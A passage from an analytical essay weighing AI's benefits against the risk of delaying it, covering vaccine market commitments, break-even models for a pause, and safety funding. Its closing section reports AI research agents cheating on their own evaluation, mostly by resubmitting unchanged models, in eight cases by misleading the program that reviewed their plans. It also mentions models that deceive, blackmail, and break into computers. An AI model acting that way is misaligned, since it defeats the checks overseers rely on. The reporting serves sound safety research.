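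Amodei is more convincing when he says that people usually get to use a medicine once it exists. That is true in rich countries, where insurers or governments pay for most drugs. The main exception is a treatment that nobody can patent. If a company paid for a trial showing that a cheap old drug prevented Alzheimer's disease, every other manufacturer could sell the same pills without having paid for the trial. IFP lists such treatments among what markets may neglect even when AI makes research much cheaper.

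### Drugs for patients who can't

Income per head is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Jacob Trefethen, who makes grants for global health, has listed medical technologies that together would save around 3.6 million lives a year, including malaria vaccines and a tuberculosis vaccine for adults. IFP considers all of them achievable but doesn't expect them within five years. Few of the people these technologies would save could pay much for them.

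Donors have sometimes created a market where there was none. The best-known case concerns pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In the 2000s it killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. Companies had vaccines for it in rich countries, but according to Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC*, vaccines this complex normally take another 10 to 15 years to reach poorer ones. (Gavi is an international alliance that buys vaccines for them.)

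Part of the reason is a hold-up problem. To supply poor countries, a company must first build a large factory. Once it has spent the money, buyers can bargain the price down to little more than the cost of making each dose, because the company would rather sell at that price than not at all. A company that foresees this won't build the factory. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) presents a mathematical model in which donors solve this problem by committing themselves before the company invests.

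In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for a commitment of this kind. Companies had to supply the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, donors added another $3.50 to each of the first 21% of the doses in a contract. On average, a company therefore received:

$3.50 + 0.21 × $3.50 = about $4.24 a dose

The subsidy was about 74 cents of this. By the end of 2019 Gavi had contracts for 1.65 billion doses, so at 74 cents each the subsidies would total about $1.2 billion. Gavi had allocated $1.238 billion, according to its report for that year, *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines*.

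GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer each began by committing 30 million doses a year. Purchases then grew quickly:

| Year | Doses bought | Share of eligible children vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 7 million | 1% |
| 2012 | 58 million | 9% |
| 2014 | 100 million | 28% |
| 2016 | 164 million | 43% |
| 2018 | 149 million | 48% |

Adding the 139 million doses that Precision Vaccinations (2021) reports for 2020 brings the eleven-year total to about 1.16 billion. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, estimate that the vaccines saved 700,000 lives. If every dose cost $3.50 and donors paid all the allocated subsidies, the vaccines cost roughly $7,500 per life saved, not counting the cost of giving the injections. American regulators value saving a life at over $10 million when they write safety rules. The vaccine was therefore worth many times its cost, but the market had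 not delivered it.

Gavi spent $448 million on the vaccine in 2019. Only $74 million of that came from the commitment, and the rest came from Gavi's general funds. The commitment gave companies a reason to expand, but it would have achieved little without an ordinary aid budget to buy the doses.

It is also hard to know how much would have happened anyway. NBER's *Price Guarantee Spurred Vaccine Development for Poor Nations* (2020) compares the pneumococcal vaccine with one for rotavirus, which Gavi introduced at about the same time without a commitment. Poor countries caught up with the rest of the world nearly five years sooner on the pneumococcal vaccine. This is only one comparison, and the vaccines may have differed in other ways. Gavi's final evaluation concluded that the commitment increased supply, despite serious shortages in the first three or four years. But it found no evidence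 that the commitment sped up research on new vaccines, contrary to what NBER's title implies.

The commitment also did little for competition. The Serum Institute of India, whose vaccine cost $2 a dose, only won a contract in 2020, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries* (2020). The MSF Access Campaign (2020), run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, argues that donors agreed to pay too much because they knew too little about what the vaccine cost to make. It worries that countries won't be able to afford the vaccine once they become too rich to qualify for Gavi's help.

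AI might make the next vaccine much cheaper to discover, but somebody would still have to build the factory and buy the doses. With pneumococcal vaccines, most of the cost and delay came after the vaccines already existed. Amodei guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. The pneumococcal vaccine reached 48% of eligible children after eight years, so his guess isn't absurd. But that took $1.5 billion in pledges and an organisation dedicated to buying vaccines, and Amodei himself says that spreading AI's benefits this widely will take "a huge effort" from charities, governments and AI companies.

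### Benefits that nobody can sell

A public good is something people can enjoy whether or not they pay for it. If a city tests its sewage for new viruses and stops an outbreak, people in every other city are safer too, even though they paid nothing. Each city therefore has a reason to leave the testing to others. AI can make the tests cheaper, but the city that runs them still has to pay for them. Governments spent billions during COVID because the danger was obvious, but they find it much harder to keep spending when there is no outbreak.

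Scientific data often has the same problem. IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025), a collection of proposals for AI projects that markets are neglecting, includes one for a database of a million peptides (short chains of amino acids) to train AI to find new antibiotics. A company that built the database would also help every competitor that got hold of it. Antibiotics are also less profitable because doctors try to save new ones for infections that nothing else will cure. The collection quotes the economist Eli Dourado, who is sure that people will use AI to "make really great cat videos" but not sure that they will remove the obstacles to scientific progress.

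AI that improves public services at least has a buyer, the government, though not a very responsive one. Amodei imagines an AI that helps people get every service and benefit they are legally entitled to. Citizens would like this, but an agency with a fixed budget might not want to buy software that brings it more claims. Even willing officials have to cope with slow purchasing rules and old computers. *Acceleration is not a strategy* (2026), from the British think tank IPPR, recommends that governments put AI experts in schools, hospitals and local councils and use public contracts to encourage more ambitious products. In its *First-of-its-kind analysis of more than 3,000 UK AI firms*, IPPR judges that the industry lacks purpose, but points to exceptions such as Health Navigator, which uses AI to predict who will need hospital treatment.

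Markets are less likely to deliver AI's benefits for democracy, because rulers who want to watch or mislead their populations will pay well for AI that helps them do it. Amodei thinks AI could greatly improve both surveillance and propaganda, and concludes that people who want it to favour democracy will "have to fight for that outcome". He hopes it could also help dissidents organise and give people information that governments can't censor, but dissidents rarely have much money to spend on such tools.

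Amodei is less consistent about poverty. In one place he expects AI to relieve it almost by its nature, but elsewhere he warns that leaving the developing world behind would be "a terrible moral failure", which suggests that it could easily happen. Half of the 20% annual growth in his dream scenario comes from new technology spreading naturally, as mobile phones did across Africa without any help from charities. The other half comes from governments making better economic decisions with AI's advice. Ignoring population growth, an income of $2,000 growing at 20% a year reaches $12,400 after ten years, close to China's today. With only the growth from new technology, it reaches $5,200. That would still be extraordinary progress, but more than half of the final income in the dream scenario depends on governments following AI's advice. They might ignore it, and corrupt officials would have good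 reason to.

Within rich countries, Amodei expects markets to make new treatments cheaper over time and voters to demand access for everyone. He is more worried about income. He thinks AI could eventually become so good and so cheap that most people could no longer earn a living by working. They would then have to depend on savings, charity or the state. By Nordhaus's estimate, users get most of the gain from an innovation, but they get it through lower prices, which don't help people who have nothing to spend. Amodei suggests that a universal basic income might be a small part of the answer, but admits that nobody has a good plan.

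### More steering or fewer rules?

IFP concludes that governments and donors should steer AI towards the benefits that markets neglect, partly because governments can influence which advances come first. AI improves fastest where there is plenty of data and people can check the results quickly, and a government can change both conditions by opening up scientific records or paying for experiments. In January 2026, IFP invited more proposals for projects that "will not be built fast enough by default".

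Its main precedents are Operation Warp Speed and the Human Genome Project, which put human gene sequences into the public domain and so helped prevent companies from patenting them broadly. These are favorable examples, and governments have also steered money into many projects that failed. The pneumococcal commitment is probably a more typical success. It saved many lives, but the price was arguably too high and it had little effect on research.

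Dean Ball, who later became the main drafter of the White House's AI Action Plan, thinks institutions are the bigger obstacle. In Arena's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* (2025), he gives the example of a drug made for a single patient. American regulators normally approve a drug after it has been tested on a large group, which is impossible if every patient gets a different drug. Amodei suggests that AI could help improve the trial system. Ball doubts this would be enough, because people have had good ideas for reforming American health care for decades but lacked the political will to carry them out.

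He also fears that new AI laws will make things worse. State legislators proposed nearly 650 in 2024. Such laws would delay useful products from law-abiding companies, while criminals would ignore them. The number of proposals overstates the danger, since most bills never become law. Some delay is also useful, because if most new drugs barely work, as Amodei says, patients need trials to find out which ones do work.

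The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. IFP also calls drug approval needlessly burdensome, complains that conservation groups can repeatedly block clean energy projects, and notes that leading scientists spend almost half their time on grant paperwork. Which obstacle matters more depends on the benefit. A company with a promising cancer drug has plenty of future customers, so faster approval would help a great deal. Faster approval of a tuberculosis vaccine would save some money, but it wouldn't give patients in Malawi the money to pay for it.

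The benefits-by-default claim is therefore right about most of what people can buy for themselves, although some of it will come slowly. It is wrong about many of the benefits people cite when explaining why AI is worth the risk, such as ending malaria, preventing pandemics and lifting billions of people out of poverty. Some of these would be cheap to support by the industry's standards. The $1.5 billion that donors pledged for the pneumococcal vaccine equals about 18 hours of the spending that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026.

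## If the benefits are coming anyway, what does a delay cost?

Slowing AI down would only postpone the benefits that markets deliver without help, but people who died during the wait would never get them. Even a short delay would therefore mean the deaths of some people AI would have saved, so it is justified only if it removes enough risk to outweigh those deaths.

### The break-even for one year

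About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That makes 62 million a year, out of roughly 8.3 billion people alive. Suppose, very generously, that powerful AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. A one-year delay would then cost 62 million lives, and human extinction would cost 8.3 billion:

62 million / 8.3 billion = about 0.75%

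If the delay lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points, it therefore saves more people alive today than it lets die. Lowering the risk from 10% to 9%, for example, would save 83 million lives on average.

The break-even threshold is a little lower if AI is very dangerous, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If the initial risk is p, the threshold is roughly 0.75 × (1 − p) percentage points, or 0.6 points when p is 20%.

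A one-year delay would lead to as many deaths if the benefits arrived gradually as if they arrived all at once. Suppose AI prevented 10% of deaths in its first year, 20% in its second, and all of them from its tenth year on. Delaying each step by a year would mean 6.2 million more deaths in each of ten years, or 62 million in total. The total would be lower only if AI never prevented some of these deaths, or if other medical research would have prevented them anyway. If AI eventually prevented half of all deaths, the break-even would be about 0.37 percentage points.

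Counting years of life makes a bigger difference, because many of the people who die in a normal year are old. Suppose preventing a death gives the person 15 more years on average. Extinction would take about 40 years from the average person, by Bostrom's rounding of United Nations figures. The break-even then falls to 0.28 points. But if AI also stopped ageing, an 80-year-old would have as much to lose as a child, and the break-even would go back up to about 0.75 points.

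It drops much further if future people count. About 130 million people are born each year, so at that rate extinction would also prevent 130 billion births over the next thousand years.

| What counts | Cost of waiting a year | Cost of extinction | Break-even (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present lives, if AI prevents every death | 62 million lives | 8.3 billion lives | 0.75 |
| Present lives, if AI prevents half of all deaths | 31 million lives | 8.3 billion lives | 0.37 |
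| Years of life, if people still age | 0.93 billion years | 332 billion years | 0.28 |
| Present lives and 1,000 years of births | 62 million lives | 138 billion lives | 0.045 |

Removing 0.75 points of risk is harder when there is less risk to begin with. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that AI researchers' median estimates of the risk in surveys are 5–10%. A year's delay would have to remove about a seventh of a 5% risk but three quarters of a 1% risk, so someone who thinks AI is fairly safe has good reason to oppose waiting.

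### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Counting deaths leaves out the money and comfort that AI might bring. The economist Charles Jones includes them in a model that weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), society chooses T, the number of years for which it uses a powerful AI. In each year of use, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and there is a probability δ that the world ends. For simplicity, all the growth and risk come at once, and any survivors enjoy the higher consumption for ever. Society should keep using the AI until

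v(c) = g / δ

Here c is consumption per person and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6 today. v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money.

How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so there is a ceiling that no amount of wealth can raise well-being above. Jones sets g at 10% a year. With δ at 1%, society should stop when v reaches 10:

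| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplies by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5. That is less than v, which is already 6, so society shouldn't use the AI at all, whatever γ is. Jones says he made up both values of δ, so no one can use the model to decide whether to go ahead.

In his second model, AI can also lengthen lives. Society either adopts AI and faces a one-time risk of extinction at the start, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, and the death rate may halve, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking.

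| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%, because well-being on Jones's scale is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Infinite wealth is therefore worth at most a seventh of what people would be risking. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people closer to that ceiling anyway, which halves the value of reaching it immediately.

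Longer lives justify far more risk because an extra year of life doesn't lose value in this way. The effect is even stronger when Jones gives the distant future much more weight. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk then falls to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but rises to 91% if it does. Someone who expects AI mainly to make people richer should therefore be much more cautious than someone who expects it to cure ageing.

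But these thresholds apply to a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it. If the benefits are coming anyway, the alternative is to adopt it later. Jones notes that it may be best to wait while safety work can still lower the risk. He doesn't calculate how much a short wait would have to lower the risk to be worthwhile, but we can do so with his formulas. With γ at 2, infinite consumption and a small initial risk, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it removes more than about 0.29 percentage points of risk, or 0.72 points if AI would also halve the death rate. A society could therefore reasonably accept a 7% risk rather than give up AI for ever, and still wait a year to reduce that risk to 6%.

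Houlden's forum post *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends Jones's model to pauses. Houlden later found an error in the code for the pause results, and some pauses are worthwhile in the corrected version.

### Bostrom's two answers

Nick Bostrom has written about what delay would lose both for all possible future people and for those already alive, with very different results. In 2003 he estimated the "astronomical waste" from settling other galaxies later than we could. Even on his lowest estimate, every second of delay loses room for over ten trillion human lives. He still concluded that safety should come before speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and arriving a few years late loses very little compared with never arriving. He calculated that, for someone who wants as many good lives as possible, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of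 more than 10 million years.

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only people who already exist, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He assumes that successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give people an average of about 1,400 more years of life instead of 40. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

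These limits, like Jones's, compare now with never. Bostrom then lets the launch wait while safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has a table of the best delays, which includes these:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
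| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

An early launch can be best if safety progress is very slow, because people gain little by waiting, or very fast, because the work is soon done. Other assumptions also change the best launch date. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, discounting the future at 3% a year lengthens the best delay from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now, the best delay drops to zero.

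Bostrom overstates how many people would die during a short delay, so his table favours waiting much less than his model would with realistic death rates. To get a life expectancy of 40 years, he makes the simplifying assumption that 2.5% of people die every year, or about 207 million. The current rate is only 0.75% by his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, because most people alive today will die several decades from now. Using 0.75% in his formula lengthens the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year from 8 months to about 11 years. Eleven years is a little too long, since today's population will die faster as it ages, but even a death rate of 1% gives nearly nine years.

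He also considers when a pause would be most useful. He expects safety work to advance quickly once researchers can study a finished system, then to slow down as they run out of easy problems. In one scenario, the system is five years away, and safety work lowers the risk by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% for a year, then 5% again. If the initial risk is 20%, the best pause lasts about nine months, between the system's completion and its release. If people could also choose how fast to build the system, he thinks they should build it sooner and still pause before releasing it.

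This advice depends on his guess about when safety work is most productive. It also assumes that a system is safe to keep and study before release, which is doubtful after a year in which unreleased models broke into other companies' computers.

### Who pays for the delay

A delay is much worse for some people than for others. As Bostrom points out, people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose if superintelligence goes wrong, and less time to wait for it to become safer. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many philosophers think it should, their situation is an argument for developing superintelligence faster. Jones similarly expects poor people to accept more risk, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

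But poor people gain from faster AI development only if somebody pays for what markets won't supply them. Otherwise, rushing would expose them to the same risk of extinction as everyone else, for much less benefit.

The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient can accept a 20% chance of dying on the operating table, but a surgeon may not impose that risk on a patient who wants to wait. With superintelligence, a few companies or governments would choose for everyone. Many people also think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, and would not treat a death from AI as equal to a death from cancer that AI might have cured. On that view, a delay would still have to reduce risk to be justified, but by less than the break-even requires.

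Jones mentions another objection to simply counting deaths. His model treats the certain death of 10% of people as equal to a 10% chance that everyone dies, but many people think extinction is worse because nobody would be left to recover. Not everyone agrees that society should give much weight to people who don't exist yet. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one participant replied to a critic that voters and governments seldom care much about people in future millennia, or even about living people in other countries. That is true of most politics, but it doesn't show that those voters and governments are right.

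### How a delay could go wrong

A delay might not remove any risk. In Gan's model, the danger from having a powerful system grows the longer people run it, while the danger from moving to a stronger one is the same however slowly they do it. Slower development therefore adds to the total danger unless people use the time to make AI safer. Bostrom argues that a pause would also prolong people's exposure to other threats, such as engineered diseases, that more advanced AI might have helped prevent.

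Gan says nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. As an example, Gan uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It puts the risk of catastrophe at 75% if AI development goes at full speed and 40% under strict safety rules, which Gan treats as equivalent to a 12-month pause. That 35-point drop would be more than 40 times the break-even reduction, but it comes from one group's judgement of a particularly dangerous scenario.

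In Gan's example, whether the developer can keep the final system below his limit on risk and still meet its deadline depends on how productive safety research is. The developer needs at least 17.2 months of safety research, even if it uses all its computing power for that. Its deadline is 30 months away, which allows 18 months for development at full speed and 12 months of delay. If the research is less than about 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the limit and the deadline. If it is as productive as he assumes, the plan that loses the least value, among those he considers, starts with 7.5 months of safety research. Customers then lose 4.1% of the value they would have got from AI over five years.

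A delay could also let a less careful developer take the lead. Suppose a one-year delay would lower the risk by two percentage points if the leader stayed ahead, but raise it by 30 if a reckless rival overtook it. The delay would then be worthwhile only if the chance of being overtaken was below about 4%. The AI Futures Project thinks a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading country halted completely, so the danger would increase quickly after that. This is the strongest objection to one country delaying for a long time, but it is much weaker if the rival also stops.

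The last danger is that a pause never ends. Bostrom suggests that whoever decides when to launch may always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer. He thinks a company that pauses alone is unlikely to cause this, because its competitors will catch up, whereas a worldwide ban could become permanent.

How bad a permanent ban would be depends on the benefits it would prevent. If superintelligence would give everyone 1,400 years of life, losing it forever would be almost as bad for living people as extinction. Each 1% chance of a permanent ban would then add nearly one percentage point to the risk a delay must remove to be worthwhile. If AI would only make people richer, even infinitely richer, each 1% chance would add about 0.07 points in Jones's model with γ set to 2.

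People who think powerful AI is inevitable should worry less about a permanent ban and more about rivals, since on their view somebody will eventually build it. They can't consistently argue both that nobody can stop AI and that a pause would probably stop it for good.

### Which inputs decide the matter

A one-year delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.05 to 0.75 percentage points, depending on whom we count and what AI does for them. Estimates of how the delay would change the risk vary far more, from an increase, if a reckless rival takes the lead, to a cut of 35 points. Better figures on deaths or economic growth would therefore do little to settle whether a delay is worthwhile. That depends much more on whether safety work in the extra year would make AI safer and whether the leading developers would wait together.

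## Does safety work change the outcome more than work on the benefits?

Even if safety work makes AI safer, the same money and people might do more good by improving AI's benefits. The leverage argument is about this choice, and a short formula shows which facts it depends on.

### The leverage argument as a formula

Let p be the risk of a catastrophe that wipes out everything AI would have brought, and B the value of AI's benefits if there is no catastrophe. The expected value of AI is then:

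value = (1 − p) × B

If p is 10%, cutting it to 9% raises this value from 0.90 × B to 0.91 × B, a gain of about 1.1%. Raising B by 1.1% would do just as much good, so which kind of work changes the outcome more depends on what would have happened anyway. If markets would have supplied 90% of an improvement in B without help, the people who worked on it added only a tenth of it. They would have to improve AI's benefits by about 11% to match a one-percentage-point cut in p.

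But markets may supply some of the safety too. Let d be the share of the extra benefits that markets would have supplied anyway, and s the same share for the extra safety. Cutting the risk by Δp is then worth as much as raising the benefits by:

Δp × (1 − s) / ((1 − p) × (1 − d))

The table starts with p at 10%, a cut of one percentage point, d at 90% and s at zero.

| Assumptions | Rise in benefits that would match the safety work |
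|---|---|
| As above | 11% |
| The risk is 50%, and the work still removes one point | 20% |
| The risk is 1%, and the work removes a tenth of it | 1.0% |
| Markets would have supplied only half of the extra benefits | 2.2% |
| Nobody else would have supplied the extra benefits | 1.1% |
| Markets would have supplied 90% of the extra safety too | 1.1% |
| The catastrophe destroys only half of AI's benefits | 5.3% |
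| The catastrophe also destroys existing things worth as much as AI's benefits | 22% |

The leverage argument is strong when markets supply the benefits but not the safety. It is much weaker when markets supply both equally well, or when they neglect the benefit, as with vaccines for people who can't pay. The last row matters because a catastrophe that killed everyone would destroy much more than AI's benefits, and the simple formula leaves out that additional loss.

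Unless the initial risk is very high, it hardly affects the value of removing one percentage point of risk. But it greatly affects how hard a point is to remove. A risk of half a percent, for example, cannot be reduced by a whole point. The formula also leaves out cost. If removing a point of risk costs a hundred times as much as raising the benefits by 11%, the money should go to the benefits.

### Do markets supply safety too?

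Companies have good commercial reasons to make AI safer in ways their customers notice. A bank won't buy a chatbot that invents account balances. OpenAI shelved a risky model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but business customers would probably have found it hard to trust anyway.

The threat of lawsuits also affects what companies do. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% when manufacturers faced a possible extension of product liability. This doesn't show that implants became safer, and some patients may have missed out on useful ones. Insurers could be better at telling safe models from dangerous ones, since they could inspect a company's models before covering it, as they inspect factories for fire risks. So far, some major insurers have instead tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

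None of this works well for a catastrophe, because no company could pay for one. American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, Anthropic's entire market value of $1.5 trillion would cover about 150,000 deaths. If a model had a 1% chance of killing everyone in the United States, the expected loss to Americans would be about $34 trillion. Shareholders could lose at most $1.5 trillion, so their expected loss would be $15 billion, less than a two-thousandth as much. They would also be risking their own lives, which should worry them more, but only if they believe the danger is real.

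Many of the people at risk are not customers. Hugging Face, for example, had not accepted the risk of a break-in through any purchase from OpenAI. Competition adds to the problem because a developer with only a short lead over its rivals has little time for testing.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which companies bear only part of the harm they cause. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have switched won't be able to go back. A disaster seems less likely the longer nothing goes wrong, so society does best if a few sectors switch early and the rest follow later. Companies switch too soon because they ignore the harm they don't bear. They may also switch in the wrong order, because AI can be most profitable where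 it does the most harm. For example, a social media platform might make money from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy.

In an example from the 2023 version of the paper, Acemoglu and Lensman put the initial chance of a disaster at 20% and assume that half the sectors couldn't switch back. If the old technology grows by 2% a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if the new one grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when the new technology grows faster because the potential damage grows with it.

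A tax on using the new technology could make companies wait. In their model, the right tax for a sector is:

tax = μ × λ × η × (δ − γ) / (ρ − g)

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is how quickly a disaster would arrive if it is, and η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. δ is the damage to society, γ is the company's share of that damage, ρ is the interest rate, and g is the new technology's growth rate. Damages and tax are both multiples of the sector's output. In one example with the slower-growing technology, λ is 5% a year, ρ is 4%, the damage would be four times the sector's output, and the company would bear half of it. The tax starts at 71% of output. After 31 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to 5% and the tax to 18%.

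Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution about these results. Their model requires growth to stay below the interest rate, so it doesn't cover the kind of boom Amodei imagines. It also describes how fast companies adopt a technology, not how fast they develop it. Still, it supports the fairly general conclusion that markets will supply a lot of the safety that customers can see and pay for, so s is high for a chatbot's factual errors. s is probably low for a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people, which is the case the leverage argument depends on.

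### How much is safety worth?

If markets supply too little safety, somebody else has to decide how much to fund. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will develop AI and considers only how much to spend on reducing the danger. He compares AI with COVID, when Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than American GDP per head.

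In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He calculates that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was small or the spending achieved little.

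The calculation in this draft, from March 2025, appears to contain a mistake. Ten years of spending at 15.8% of GDP comes to about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to compare the full value of a life with the cost of one year's spending, although the spending goes on for ten years. Counting all ten years has the same effect as making the risk ten times smaller:

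| Risk of extinction | Best yearly spending, if all ten years count |
|---|---|
| 1% | nothing |
| 5% | 8.3% of GDP |
| 10% | 15.8% of GDP |

With this correction, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. AI researchers' median estimates of 5–10% are well above that, although they don't refer to a ten-year period. Jones's conclusion still holds for people who accept estimates of that size, but not for someone who puts the risk at 1%.

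The effectiveness of the spending matters just as much, and Jones had to guess it. Even 1% of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, and there are far too few safety researchers to use that much well. His model also weighs safety against ordinary consumption, such as cars and holidays, so someone choosing between a safety project and a vaccine project still needs to know what the vaccine project would achieve.

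### If economic forces fix AI's arrival, why not its risks?

People who make the leverage argument can seem to apply economics selectively. If competition is strong enough to guarantee that somebody builds powerful AI, it might also determine how carefully they build it, because any company that took extra time to be careful would lose to one that didn't.

The usual reply is that people can still influence the order and quality of safeguards even if the technology is bound to arrive. For example, nobody could plausibly have stopped the car by the time Ford launched the Model T in 1908. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt only in 1959, and many countries took another decade or more to make drivers wear one. A seat belt is a strap and a buckle, so manufacturers could have fitted it much earlier and saved many lives without delaying the car.

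Bostrom's differential technological development is a policy based on this observation. According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress*, he proposed it as an alternative to slowing down technology as a whole. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) uses low-emission energy as its main precedent, as Drago does. The technologies this policy favors can protect people from a dangerous technology or replace it with a safer one.

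Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes an early example of this idea from China's Warring States period. The followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours, but they also developed defensive methods and helped besieged cities, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. They could do this without any agreement to stop building siege engines.

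Slowing down dangerous technologies requires an agreement, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) warns that the necessary coordination may be hard to achieve. If the inevitability claim is true, much of that slowdown is impossible, but anyone with money or skill can still help speed up protective technologies, because that doesn't require an agreement.

Skill may be the more important of the two. Drago points out that few people can meaningfully advance AI, and that Meta reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars, which the researcher turned down. With so few experts, where they choose to work affects what gets developed first. The same must be true of safety research, which has even fewer.

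But a company in a race will use a safeguard only if it is cheap or compulsory. OpenAI expected monitoring to add roughly 20% to the computing bills for its most capable models. A company struggling to pay its bills might skip monitoring at that price, but it probably wouldn't if monitoring added only 2%. Research can therefore reduce the risk by making precautions cheap enough for even a careless company to accept. This answers the consistency objection for cheap safeguards, but the objection still holds for expensive ones unless governments require them.

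Safety work also can't change the outcome if disaster is impossible or certain. Amodei rejects both extremes. He compares training a model to growing something rather than building it, and says developers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat. But he thinks arguments for inevitable disaster rest on hidden assumptions, such as that an AI will pursue a single goal with complete consistency. He believes the odds are good if people act decisively. He runs an AI company and so has a stake in this view, but it fits the evidence that models misbehave in many ways and that training can change how often they do.

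### What safety research has achieved

Some of the most detailed recent evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways of training other models to behave better. The agents worked on ten known problems, including deception, power seeking, inventing facts and telling users what they want to hear.

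Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared the results with each other. They couldn't copy a stronger model's answers. A separate program scored each trained model on three to five tests and disqualified it if it became significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The researchers kept one more test secret from the agents so that a method couldn't succeed just by fitting the known tests.

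On all ten problems, the best method improved the model's score on the secret test. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and usually worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The improvements were partial. In two runs on flattery, for example, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours, and cost about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a human. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unfair, because the humans had up to eight hours to write down an idea and no chance to test and improve it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

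A smaller experiment, in which a weaker model helped to train a stronger one, may be the most important for the future. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its safety training. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the early version's safety score to 65%, close to the released version's 72%. Sonnet used the same kind of test to choose the examples and to measure success, so 65% is probably a little too high. Two of the three researchers have ties to Anthropic, which has an interest in a positive result.

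The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight they tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of this affected the reported results. Such cheating would be much more worrying in research where nobody can check the answer with a test.

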